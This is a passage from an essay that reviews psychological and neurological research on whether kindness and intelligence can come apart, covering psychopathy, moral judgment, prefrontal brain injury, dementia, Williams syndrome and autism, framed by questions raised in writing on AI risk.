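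Individuals vary widely around these averages. About 16% of the general population has an IQ above 115. If both traits follow bell curves, about 12% of people this high in psychopathy would have an IQ that high under the smaller correlation, and about 4% under the larger. Even under the larger correlation, about 1 in 400 of them would have an IQ above 130, compared with 1 in 44 in the general population. The dispute over range restriction therefore matters a lot to whether kindness and intelligence vary independently, but it hardly affects the claim that a person can be highly intelligent without being kind.

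### Are people with psychopathy capable outside the test room?

Writers on AI risk use "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals, which a high IQ doesn't guarantee. The PCL-R makes it harder to study how this ability relates to callousness, because it counts some forms of failure as symptoms. People get points for lacking realistic long-term goals, for living off others and for being irresponsible. A callous person who plans carefully and keeps a good job scores nothing on these items and may not reach the cut-off of 30 for psychopathy. Studies of high scorers will therefore find a good deal of incompetence that has nothing to do with callousness.

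Some of the incompetence also appears in laboratory tasks. In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, offenders learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When responses could either win or lose money, offenders with psychopathy kept responding to losing numbers more often than other offenders. When they could only lose money, they learned about as well as the others. So they can learn from punishment but tend not to while pursuing a reward, as Newman's attention-based account of psychopathy would predict. This is a serious handicap in ordinary life, where most worthwhile plans involve both reward and risk.

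Researchers who study "successful psychopathy" hope to find people who are callous but not impaired. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, start from the view that callous, unemotional "primary" psychopathy is associated with success in careers and education, and impulsive "secondary" psychopathy with crime. But Michels finds no convincing evidence that people with strong dark triad traits are getting ahead, and argues that it's a mistake to ask how they manipulate others so well before showing that they do.

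The best evidence on leadership is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé. People with more psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly less effective as leaders. They were clearly worse at inspiring and developing subordinates. In men, psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive link with both becoming a leader and being an effective one, while in women they were linked to being less effective.

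These correlations are too small to support the popular idea that callousness helps people reach top positions. They are also weak evidence about callousness in particular, because groups may choose leaders for confidence and calm, and some psychopathy questionnaires count both as psychopathic. They do show that psychopathic traits are not much of an obstacle to a career. However, the people in these studies mostly had mild traits, and someone with no concern for others might do considerably worse.

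In the population as a whole, higher intelligence goes with less offending. For people high in psychopathy, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite conflicting studies. Muñoz and colleagues (2008) found that the more intelligent among them committed more violence, while Salekin and colleagues (2010) found no relation between IQ and offending. Neither result suggests that intelligence can reliably replace kindness in restraining callous people, even though a clever person can see that crime is rarely worth the risk.

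### Are clever people kinder in the ordinary range?

For most people, who are neither exceptionally kind nor psychopathic, the best measures of kindness are personality questionnaires. Agreeableness, which covers getting along with others, is one of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. It has almost no overall relation to intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reports that only two of the five traits, openness and neuroticism, have shown reproducible links with giftedness.

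In *Of Anchors & Sails*, a book-length set of meta-analyses, Stanek and Ones (2023) find that this average combines two opposite patterns. They divide agreeableness into compassion and politeness. Compassion correlates at .26 with general mental ability, in data from 357,568 people. Politeness, which means following rules of conduct and avoiding belligerence, correlates mostly negatively with ability, such as −.12 with induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and −.16 with quantitative reasoning.

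Compassion is much closer to kindness than politeness is, so this is the strongest evidence that clever people tend to be kinder. A correlation of .26 predicts people with an IQ of 130 to be, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean in compassion, or more compassionate than roughly 70% of people. About 30% of them would still be less compassionate than average.

There are several reasons to be careful with this figure. Despite the huge number of participants, it comes from only 17 samples, and one of them, a survey of American high-school students called Project Talent, is so large that it probably dominates the result. In an appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report that most of their results changed little without the survey, but those that did change tended to become weaker. They also corrected the correlations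 for unreliable measurement, which makes them larger than those in the raw data.

Compassion correlates more strongly with tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary, mathematics and social studies (about .27 on average), than with tests of induction (.13). A stable home and a good school could plausibly make a teenager both better informed and more considerate, or at least better at giving considerate answers on a questionnaire. If so, part of the link between compassion and ability comes from upbringing rather than from intelligence itself.

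Narrower traits that sound just as kind don't show the same pattern. Tender-mindedness correlates at −.11 with induction. Nurturance correlates slightly positively with general knowledge (.14), but negatively with quantitative reasoning (−.14) and knowledge of science (−.21). People who describe themselves as less manipulative tend to do slightly better on several tests, though they produce fewer ideas when asked to think of many. The measured link between kindness and intelligence therefore depends heavily on which questionnaire a researcher uses to measure kindness.

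Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −.24 between agreeableness and general intelligence in 299 Spanish university students. The students were mostly women and had all qualified for university, so they are a poor guide to the general population. The questionnaire measured agreeableness as a whole, and if politeness made up much of the score, the result may not conflict with Stanek and Ones's.

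Stanek and Ones offer their own explanation, which is that being polite takes effort and self-control that a person could put into learning, while being compassionate earns goodwill that may later be useful. This could well be how the traits develop. But a questionnaire would have trouble distinguishing people who care about others from people who help because it benefits them.

### Do clever people give more when money is at stake?

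Economic games avoid the problem of flattering answers by making generosity cost money. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. The stranger can't respond, so a purely selfish player gives nothing.

Results on intelligence in the dictator game are mixed, sometimes within one study. In *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (2013), Chen, Chiu and colleagues compared students' choices with their university grades and their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students with higher scores on the SAT's mathematics section gave more in the game. Students with higher grades gave less, although they were more generous in a second set of decisions with smaller stakes. Grades partly reflect effort and ambition, so the SAT result may say more about intelligence, but it is weak evidence that clever people are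 kinder.

The effect of intelligence is much clearer in games that players repeat with the same partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating always earns more points. But suppose there's a 75% chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and the other player cooperates until cheated, then cheats in every later round. Steady cooperation then earns an average of 3 × 4 = 12 points. Cheating in every round earns 5 points in the first round and an average of 3 over the rest, for a total of 8. So even a player who cares nothing for the partner should cooperate, because it earns more points.

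If the chance of another round is only 25%, the same calculation gives 4 points for cooperating and about 5.3 for cheating, so the selfish player should cheat. A kind player might cooperate in both versions. Intelligence helps a player see how the two versions differ and resist a quick gain when it would lose them more points later.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They grouped participants by whether they scored higher or lower on an intelligence test and had each group play repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, the higher-scoring groups began to cooperate most of the time, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups. The effect was strong where players had to weigh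 a short-run gain against a long-run loss, as the foresight explanation predicts.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos also sorted people by agreeableness. The more agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but the difference soon faded. Over many rounds, understanding the game mattered more than agreeableness, so someone who watched only the later rounds could easily mistake the more intelligent groups for the kinder ones.

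### What about people who are exceptionally kind?

Giving a kidney to a stranger is hard to explain as far-sighted self-interest. The donor undergoes surgery and a long recovery for someone they may never meet, and can't expect the favour to be returned. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and her colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 people who had not donated. The donors had a larger right amygdala on average, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Marsh and her colleagues present this as the opposite of what earlier studies had found in psychopathy, although later reviews have made the psychopathy findings look less secure.

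Studies of kidney donors provide less evidence about intelligence. Researchers often choose a comparison group with a similar average IQ, which is evidence that unusual intelligence doesn't explain the differences in donors' brain scans. But because the researchers matched the groups on purpose, the comparison can't show whether donors are more intelligent than the public. Hospitals also turn away volunteers who don't understand the risks, so kidney donors are the wrong group in which to look for people with low measured intelligence who care warmly about others. Finding such people would complete a double dissociation.

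## Do people with psychopathy know right from wrong?

The weak link between psychopathy and IQ doesn't resolve an older philosophical objection. Moral rationalists hold that morality is a matter of reason, so anyone who thinks clearly enough can see that another person's suffering is a reason not to cause it. If they are right, someone who sees no such reason is thinking badly, even if they do well on an IQ test, and kindness isn't separable from intelligence.

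"Knowing right from wrong" can mean knowing a norm, sincerely judging by it, or being moved by it. A non-religious cook in a kosher restaurant may know that the rules forbid mixing meat and milk without thinking it's wrong to mix them. An observant customer does think it's wrong, but may still eat a cheeseburger. Someone with psychopathy could be like the cook or like the customer, or might not know the rules at all.

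### Can they tell moral wrongs from broken conventions?

Much of the debate rests on the moral/conventional task. A researcher describes a misdeed, such as talking in class or hitting another child, and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The philosopher Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking in class would then be fine but hitting would not. Talking in class is a conventional wrong, which depends on what an authority permits, and hitting is a moral wrong, which doesn't.

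In 1995 James Blair gave the task to 20 patients in British psychiatric hospitals, ten of them with psychopathy. He expected those ten to treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only because someone forbids it. Instead, they tended to say that no misdeed was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did when explaining why an act was wrong. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential, and many philosophers have relied on it.

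Blair argued that people who aren't troubled by a victim's distress never learn to see harm as a special kind of wrong. But patients who hope to be released have a motive to call everything wrong. That motive doesn't explain why the patients with psychopathy seldom mentioned victims, since mentioning them would also have made a good impression. Maaike Cima and her colleagues also doubt the research because the adults were answering questions written for children, and because young people with psychopathic traits seem to err in the other direction, calling most acts permissible. It's unclear why the same lack of feeling would have opposite effects at different ages.

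In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive for prisoners to call every act a moral wrong to look good. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and the other half broke only conventions, then asked them to say which were which. Anyone who called everything a moral wrong would get half the answers wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but some facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

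This is better evidence than Blair's because it comes from more than five times as many participants, but it answers a narrower question. Because the task has correct answers, it tests only whether prisoners know which acts other people consider moral wrongs. The cook in the kosher restaurant would pass a similar test on dietary law. The link with IQ gives rationalists some support because it suggests that general ability helps people draw moral distinctions, but someone can draw them without caring about anyone.

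### Do they judge moral dilemmas differently?

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the first version, flipping a switch would save them by sending the train towards one other person. In the second, the way to save them is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the train's path. Most people find pushing the man less acceptable, though the number of deaths is the same. If this is because of an emotional reaction to hurting someone directly, people with psychopathy should be more willing to push.

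In 2010, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared the moral judgements of 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 offenders without it and 35 men with no criminal record. All the offenders were from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre. Those with psychopathy showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful task, unlike the other two groups, so their emotional responses seemed unusually flat. Yet all three groups judged direct, physical harm less acceptable than harm at a distance, and each group accepted each kind of harm about as often as the others did. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

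The study was too small to support such a firm conclusion. With groups of 14 and 35, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The men with psychopathy were more accepting of harm on 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which directly harming one person would benefit others, though not by a statistically significant margin.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at .14 with unusual moral judgment overall. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas and .10 for tests of moral reasoning, though the latter was not statistically significant. Cima's study could easily have missed a correlation of .16, which corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between equal-sized groups. But the true link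 may be weaker than .14, because published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones .03.

An unusual judgment isn't necessarily mistaken, either. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficit, though a utilitarian philosopher might give the same answer after careful thought. Their results for moral reasoning are easier to interpret. In the most common test, people say which considerations matter most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to general principles such as human rights (r = −.22 across five samples). On a different questionnaire, they gave less weight to harm (−.26) and fairness (−.17) when judging right and wrong.

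Both tests measure what people think is important, so low scores could come from indifference as easily as from ignorance. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which the more callous men appealed to advanced moral principles more often, while those who scored higher on the other three facets of psychopathy did so less often. The sample is tiny, but *Rational, emotional, or both?* also reports that different facets are associated with opposite choices in dilemmas. Total psychopathy scores could therefore hide differences between facets, as they do for empathy.

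*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, by Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh, suggests that the usual dilemmas involve the wrong kind of harm. People can answer them by applying abstract principles, without imagining how a victim feels. In three studies of volunteers from the general public, psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening someone but made little difference to judgments about physical harm. This fits Blair's emphasis on distress, and it suggests that the deficit in moral judgment may be real but limited to certain kinds of harm.

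### Do they mean what they say?

A person who recites moral rules correctly may not believe them. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people with psychopathy use moral language "in inverted commas", to manipulate others or to fit in. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether the words triggered a negative reaction in under a second, too fast for deliberate control. Prisoners low in psychopathy had this reaction. Those high in psychopathy showed little or none of it, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

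Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Aharoni's co-authors, infers that people high in psychopathy can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. The experiment is a clever way around the problem of lying. But he models it on research into implicit bias, where people who sincerely believe in racial equality still have automatic negative reactions to some races. If a belief can be sincere when automatic reactions contradict it, then the lack of an automatic reaction to "murder" doesn't show that someone who calls murder wrong is insincere. It may show only that their belief has little emotional force.

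Another approach is to ask people separately about society's standards and their own. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. People high in psychopathy should give unusual answers to both questions if they misunderstand society's norms, but only to the personal question if they know the norms and don't share them. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right, so "they know but don't care" is too simple, at least for people with mild traits.

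Some evidence also suggests that people can judge an act to be wrong without being moved to avoid it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a French study, found that students high in these traits differed from others in what they said they would do in a dilemma, but not in what they said was acceptable. However, the choices were imaginary, and someone willing to admit to an immoral choice may simply care less about making a good impression.

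### Is callousness a failure of reason?

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopathy to argue against moral rationalism. In his view, psychopaths reason about as well as other people but lack the normal emotional response to suffering and fail to treat harm as a distinct kind of wrong. He concluded that moral judgment must depend partly on feeling, a view called sentimentalism. In an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Russell Blackford summarises Nichols's related argument that rational Martians with different emotions from ours wouldn't share our moral norms, and that they wouldn't be making an intellectual mistake, however much they appalled us.

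Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, replies that the evidence cited against rationalism is compatible with it. She argues that psychopaths don't reason normally, because they have a poor grasp of what it means to have an end and of the reasons that an end creates. Someone who wants to be free next year has a reason not to rob a shop tonight, but people with psychopathy often act as though they had no such reason. They neglect their own future interests much as they neglect other people's, so it is plausible that both kinds of neglect have the same cause.

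Heidi Maibom makes a more modest rationalist case. Like Newman, she thinks people with psychopathy become fixed on a goal, and she argues that they then lose track of other things, including moral rules and other people's welfare. She repeats Hare's story of a man on his way to a party who had forgotten his wallet and bludgeoned a shopkeeper to get beer without paying. She also mentions the serial killer Ted Bundy, who distrusted his lawyer, represented himself in court and made his own situation worse.

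These stories prove little, as Maibom accepts. She describes the deficits found in laboratory studies as subtle, and hesitates to go as far as Kennett because the decision-making of people with psychopathy isn't generally impaired. Many people also plan badly without being callous, which is a problem for both philosophers. A rationalist needs to find a fault in reasoning that callous people usually have and kind people usually lack, and poor planning doesn't seem to be it.

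But Nichols's argument is also in doubt, because it relies on Blair's finding that people with psychopathy fail the moral/conventional task, and Aharoni and colleagues didn't confirm that finding. If people with little feeling for others can distinguish moral from conventional rules, the task is no longer evidence that moral judgment depends on feeling. In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths warn more broadly that philosophers have read the research selectively, treating serious moral impairments as established when the studies, taken together, don't support this. According to *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025), many philosophers now agree that laboratory research leaves open whether people with psychopathy understand morality well enough to be responsible for what they do.

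Still, either view would support the claim that kindness is separable from intelligence. If Nichols is right, people can reason well while lacking both kindness and a proper understanding of morality. If Cima and her colleagues are right, people can even understand morality without being kind, so teaching someone what is wrong may do nothing to make them care. Such people would be the real-life amoralists that Dung describes, and the philosopher Chris Zarpentine notes that psychopaths are a common example.

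Some rationalists could answer that anyone unmoved by another's suffering is irrational by definition, even if they reach all their own goals. This would save rationalism, but it would make kindness part of reason only in a sense that has little to do with ability, because a mind could be irrational in that sense and still be very good at reaching its goals.

Coates (2017) defends rationalism differently in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, arguing that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. A lack of feeling could then itself be a failure of reason. This would threaten the claim that kindness is separable from intelligence if the same feelings made people both kind and prudent. But fear of losing one's own money and sorrow at someone else's loss are different feelings, and a person could have the first without the second.

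Kennett and Maibom pose the more serious challenge, because the defects they describe would make people worse at reaching their own goals. If those defects also cause callousness, that would be evidence against a separate mechanism for kindness, as Newman's account is. It would be weaker evidence that a capable mind must be kind, since people whose planning is only slightly impaired can still be very capable.

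## Can injury or a developmental condition separate kindness from intelligence?

Psychopathy is at best a single dissociation, in which concern for others is weak and intelligence is mostly normal. It also begins early in life, so nobody can compare people before and after its onset. Brain injuries allow that comparison, and some developmental conditions might provide the reverse case, in which people with low measured intelligence care about others as much as anyone does.

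### What do adults lose after prefrontal damage?

Much of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes the best-known modern patient in this research, an accountant called EVR. He was 35 when surgeons removed a large tumour that had been pressing on both frontal lobes, leaving damage to this region. Two years later, his verbal IQ was 120, his non-verbal IQ was 108, and his memory was excellent.

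EVR nevertheless lost all his savings in a building venture, was fired by several employers for lateness and disorganisation, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, according to *Economic and social values in the brain*. Eslinger and Damasio, who published the case in 1985, coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for the change in his personality, according to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*. But EVR is a poor example of lost kindness. Loring and Meador note that his manners and temper stayed appropriate, and he probably harmed himself most. His case mainly shows that a person can keep a high IQ while losing the practical judgment needed to reach their goals.

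Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, report a clearer loss of concern for others. J.S., an electrical engineer, had been quiet and never aggressive before a head injury damaged the underside of both frontal lobes and probably the left amygdala. Afterwards he hit nurses without regret, and once kept pushing a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. His verbal IQ of 98 and non-verbal IQ of 92 were average, but a reading test used to estimate his IQ before the injury gave a score of 123, so he had probably lost a good deal of intelligence too.

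A second patient, C.L.A., makes it less likely that this loss explains J.S.'s behaviour. C.L.A. had an estimated earlier IQ of 117 and a current verbal IQ of 96, and failed every test of planning and mental control that the researchers gave, including two that J.S. passed. Yet C.L.A. behaved normally towards other people. This counts against Kennett's suggestion that people neglect others for the same reason they neglect their own future, though one patient is slim evidence.

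Unlike five prisoners with psychopathy, J.S. had trouble recognising anger and disgust in faces. Blair and Cipolotti think he no longer expected other people to get angry, an expectation that normally restrains bad behaviour. If so, part of what he lost was a deterrent that can also restrain selfish people.

The best evidence that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces kindness itself comes from Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people of similar cognitive ability. Participants repeatedly chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle hard for up to ten. Credits were worth money, which went to an anonymous stranger on half the trials. The ventromedial patients earned about a quarter less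 for the stranger than either of the other groups, but about as much for themselves.

Since the stranger couldn't repay them, the task comes close to measuring kindness as defined here. The patients made a normal effort for their own benefit, which suggests that they weren't simply apathetic. They still did some work for the stranger, however, and the amount varied with the location of the damage. Compared with patients whose injuries were elsewhere, those with damage near the midline made less effort for others, while those with damage further to the side made more.

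Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage don't seem to avoid thinking about other people's feelings. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) let participants choose whether to write about the feelings or the appearance of refugee children in photographs. Thirteen patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. The study was too small to detect any but a large difference. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing a game for money. Other participants gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. The damage may therefore make people less likely to do something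 about another person's feelings, even when they consider them.

One of Loring and Meador's cases shows why we shouldn't read too much into where an injury is. K.M. injured both frontal lobes at 16, developed epilepsy and became violent and destructive. When he was 27, surgeons removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, perhaps because he took a different version of the test, and he became pleasant and considerate towards other patients. His kindness evidently didn't need the missing tissue. Diseased tissue seems to have been disrupting healthy parts of his brain, which could happen in other patients too.

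### Does it matter when the damage happens?

Loring and Meador also describe two people, A and B, with prefrontal injuries from infancy. A was 15 months old when a vehicle ran her over, and B was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. As an adult, A stole, abused people verbally and physically, and was insensitive to her baby's needs. B lied, stole, sometimes assaulted people and did nothing for his child. Both scored in the normal range on tests of knowledge, verbal reasoning and memory, but neither could hold down a job or plan realistically for the future.

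A and B lacked moral knowledge that EVR had kept. When asked about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient for having resorted to cannibalism to survive, EVR answered that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge them. He had learned such principles decades before his tumour, whereas A and B had probably never learned them. They approached moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a child of ten might, and had few ideas about how to resolve conflicts between people.

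A and B grew up in stable homes with devoted parents, and their brothers and sisters turned out well. Normal test scores and a kind upbringing were evidently not enough to make A and B kind, which bears on whether a mind lacks kindness by default. But their general ability to learn was also impaired. In a card game, both kept choosing packs that gave large wins at first but larger losses later. Someone who learns so little from their own losses may learn little from other people's distress for the same reason. A and B's crimes were also impulsive and easy to detect, so they hardly resemble the cold strategist whom writers on AI risk have in mind.

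To check how typical such cases are, Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009) studied all seven patients in their registry with prefrontal damage from before or soon after the age of five (*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*). A and B seem to be among them. Five had social impairments with broadly normal intelligence, one had social impairments and wider cognitive problems, and one had neither. Seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain didn't show the pattern. The psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the purpose of the study, which may have made the pattern look more consistent than it was.

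The exception was a girl who had lost at least three-quarters of the ventromedial region on the right side, but functioned well at school and was only occasionally aggressive towards her siblings. She was nine, so she could still develop problems later, and B's problems became much worse after he left school. If she doesn't, her case suggests that children can sometimes develop normally with much of this region missing on one side.

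The age of injury also affects what people say they would do. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes an experiment by Taber-Thomas and colleagues in which patients judged 50 hypothetical actions. Patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in childhood were more willing than others to break moral rules or hurt people for their own benefit, such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured before age five were the most willing, while those injured as adults answered much like healthy people.

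Taber-Thomas and colleagues conclude that children need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to learn not to put themselves first, and that later damage does not undo this learning. They also found that patients injured in childhood usually approved of acts such as lying to save others from harm. These patients may therefore give some weight to other people's welfare, but too little to outweigh their own interests. However, these answers and the reassuring ones from patients injured as adults were about imaginary situations, so they required no sacrifice. In the experiment by Lockwood and colleagues, where helping took real effort, patients with ventromedial damage helped less. Their average age was 56, which suggests that many of them were injured as adults.

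### Does frontotemporal dementia remove kindness first?

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia is a progressive disease that changes people's character early on. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes how patients may make tactless or aggressive remarks and stop responding to their families' feelings. Some become unusually jolly, but *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* notes that this cheerfulness lacks warmth.

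*Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes loss of empathy as one of the most problematic social changes in the disease because it deeply affects patients' relationships. Doctors also use loss of empathy as one of the criteria for diagnosing the disease, so a deficit among diagnosed patients is partly a result of that selection.

*Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* examines whether declining cognitive ability explains patients' loss of empathy. Thirty-seven patients in the early stages of the disease and 30 healthy people judged scenes of accidental and deliberate harm. The patients had trouble understanding the scenes, judging them morally and feeling concern for the victims. Weaker planning, emotion recognition and theory of mind could account for the problems with understanding and moral judgment, but not for the lack of concern.

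This is good evidence that concern depends on something besides those abilities. But the patients aren't examples of capable people without kindness, because they had other deficits and their disease gets worse. Tests of planning and emotion recognition also can't replace an IQ score.

The disease also doesn't show where in the brain concern comes from. It damages the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places his hypothetical compassion circuit, but also the amygdala, the insula and several other areas. Researchers have likewise reported acquired sociopathy after damage to different areas, including the hypothalamus, the temporal lobes and the outer side of the prefrontal cortex.

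### Is Williams syndrome the reverse case?

Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, seems to show the opposite pattern. *The evolution of music and human social capability* describes people with the syndrome as exceedingly cheerful and at ease with strangers, although their IQ is usually far below average and they have great difficulty with numbers and spatial tasks. Their language is often good.

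But friendliness is mostly enjoyment of company, and someone can enjoy company without caring about other people's welfare. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* tested generosity more directly. In a dictator game, 17 people with Williams syndrome gave about as much as 20 typical six-year-olds of the same mental age. After watching an adult give, the people with Williams syndrome gave more than before, often more than half, while the six-year-olds gave less. In a second game, people with Williams syndrome rejected splits that left them worse off than someone else but accepted those that left them better off.

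Giving away more than half is generous, but some participants with Williams syndrome may have been copying the adult or trying to please. The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Before the adult's example, participants with Williams syndrome gave about as much as people of the same mental age, which is what we would expect if generosity depended on mental ability. To show that kindness is spared, researchers would need to compare them with typical people of their own age.

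The reverse pattern, kindness with low intelligence, almost certainly exists. Stanek and Ones's correlation of .26 between compassion and mental ability implies that about 30% of people with an IQ of 70 are more compassionate than the average person, if the correlation holds at IQs that low. But there is no well-studied group in which researchers have measured both low intelligence and a willingness to help when doing so requires some sacrifice.

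### Does autism separate understanding from caring?

Autism is often presented as the mirror image of psychopathy, with poor cognitive empathy and normal affective empathy. If this is right, the two conditions form a double dissociation within empathy, which would suggest that understanding people and caring about them rest on different mechanisms. But it wouldn't separate kindness from general intelligence.

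Some results are consistent with a developmental condition separating kindness from intelligence. *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children* compared 96 autistic children in Guangzhou with 167 non-autistic children. The autistic children did worse on tests of theory of mind, but the two groups had similar empathic traits.

Other studies find reductions in both kinds of empathy. In *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, autistic teenagers shared other people's positive feelings about as much as a control group, but shared negative feelings less. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* asked 34 autistic people and 33 others to imagine emotional situations happening to themselves, a friend or a stranger. The autistic group scored lower on both kinds of empathy. They also reported weaker emotions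 when they imagined themselves in the situation, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. Their lower affective empathy may therefore have little to do with indifference to others.

The stereotype that autistic people don't care has even weaker support. *The Mediating Role of Social Interactions and Early Psychopathological Symptoms* cites a meta-analysis by Ryan-Enright and colleagues that found much more helping and sharing among autistic children than the diagnostic criteria would suggest. The autistic children in Guangzhou did share fewer stickers in a dictator game, but those with better theory of mind shared more. A child may keep the stickers because it hasn't occurred to them that another child wants some. Tests that require participants to work out what someone else wants will tend to underestimate the kindness of people who find this difficult.

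People with psychopathy also tend to have slightly poor cognitive empathy, so neither group has difficulty with only one kind of empathy. The groups differ in which kind is more affected, though this also varies between studies.

### What would a double dissociation prove?

Neuropsychologists value double dissociations because a shortage of one general capacity can't explain both patterns. Each ability seems to depend on something the other doesn't need, or needs less.

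Two abilities can be impaired separately without each having its own mechanism. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed this with an artificial neural network that learned to link written words to their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning in the network than abstract words such as "truth". Some connections carried information forward from spelling to meaning, and others looped back and helped the network settle on the right meaning. Because concrete words had more features, they benefited more from the loops and relied less on the forward connections. Damage to the forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the loops mainly impaired concrete ones. Someone who saw only these two patterns might have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words, even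 though the same network handled both.

Kindness and planning could be related in the same way. Both might use the whole brain, with kindness relying more on connections that carry emotional reactions and planning more on those that hold a goal in mind. Damage could then impair either one much more than the other, even if no part of the brain were devoted to kindness. This separation would be weaker than the one Byrnes's compassion circuit would provide.

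Chance can also produce both patterns. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argue that these dissociations were the extremes of a bell curve. Suppose brain damage lowers kindness and reasoning equally on average, but each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between a patient's two scores would then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among 500 patients, roughly a dozen would score at least 28 points lower on kindness than on reasoning, and another dozen would show the reverse. If neurologists published only those two dozen cases, they would look like strong evidence for separate mechanisms.

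This objection applies to EVR and J.S., because doctors wrote about them for being unusual. It applies less to the group studies, since Anderson and colleagues included every suitable patient in their registry, and Lockwood and colleagues compared averages across whole groups. Neuropsychologists can fairly reply that they never meant a double dissociation to be a proof. Nick Chater doubts that double dissociations alone can reliably reveal the structure of the mind, but he accepts that findings from patients can count as evidence when researchers judge each one on its merits alongside other kinds of data.

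By that standard, there is moderately good evidence that kindness depends partly on mechanisms that IQ tests don't measure. The evidence that kindness can be lost without harming practical judgment is weaker, since EVR, J.S., A and B all managed their own lives badly. Neither Plaut's objection nor Juola and Plunkett's greatly weakens the claim that a capable mind without kindness is possible, because a single network that can lose one ability and keep most of another is enough to support it.

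## Do the genes that shape empathy also shape intelligence?

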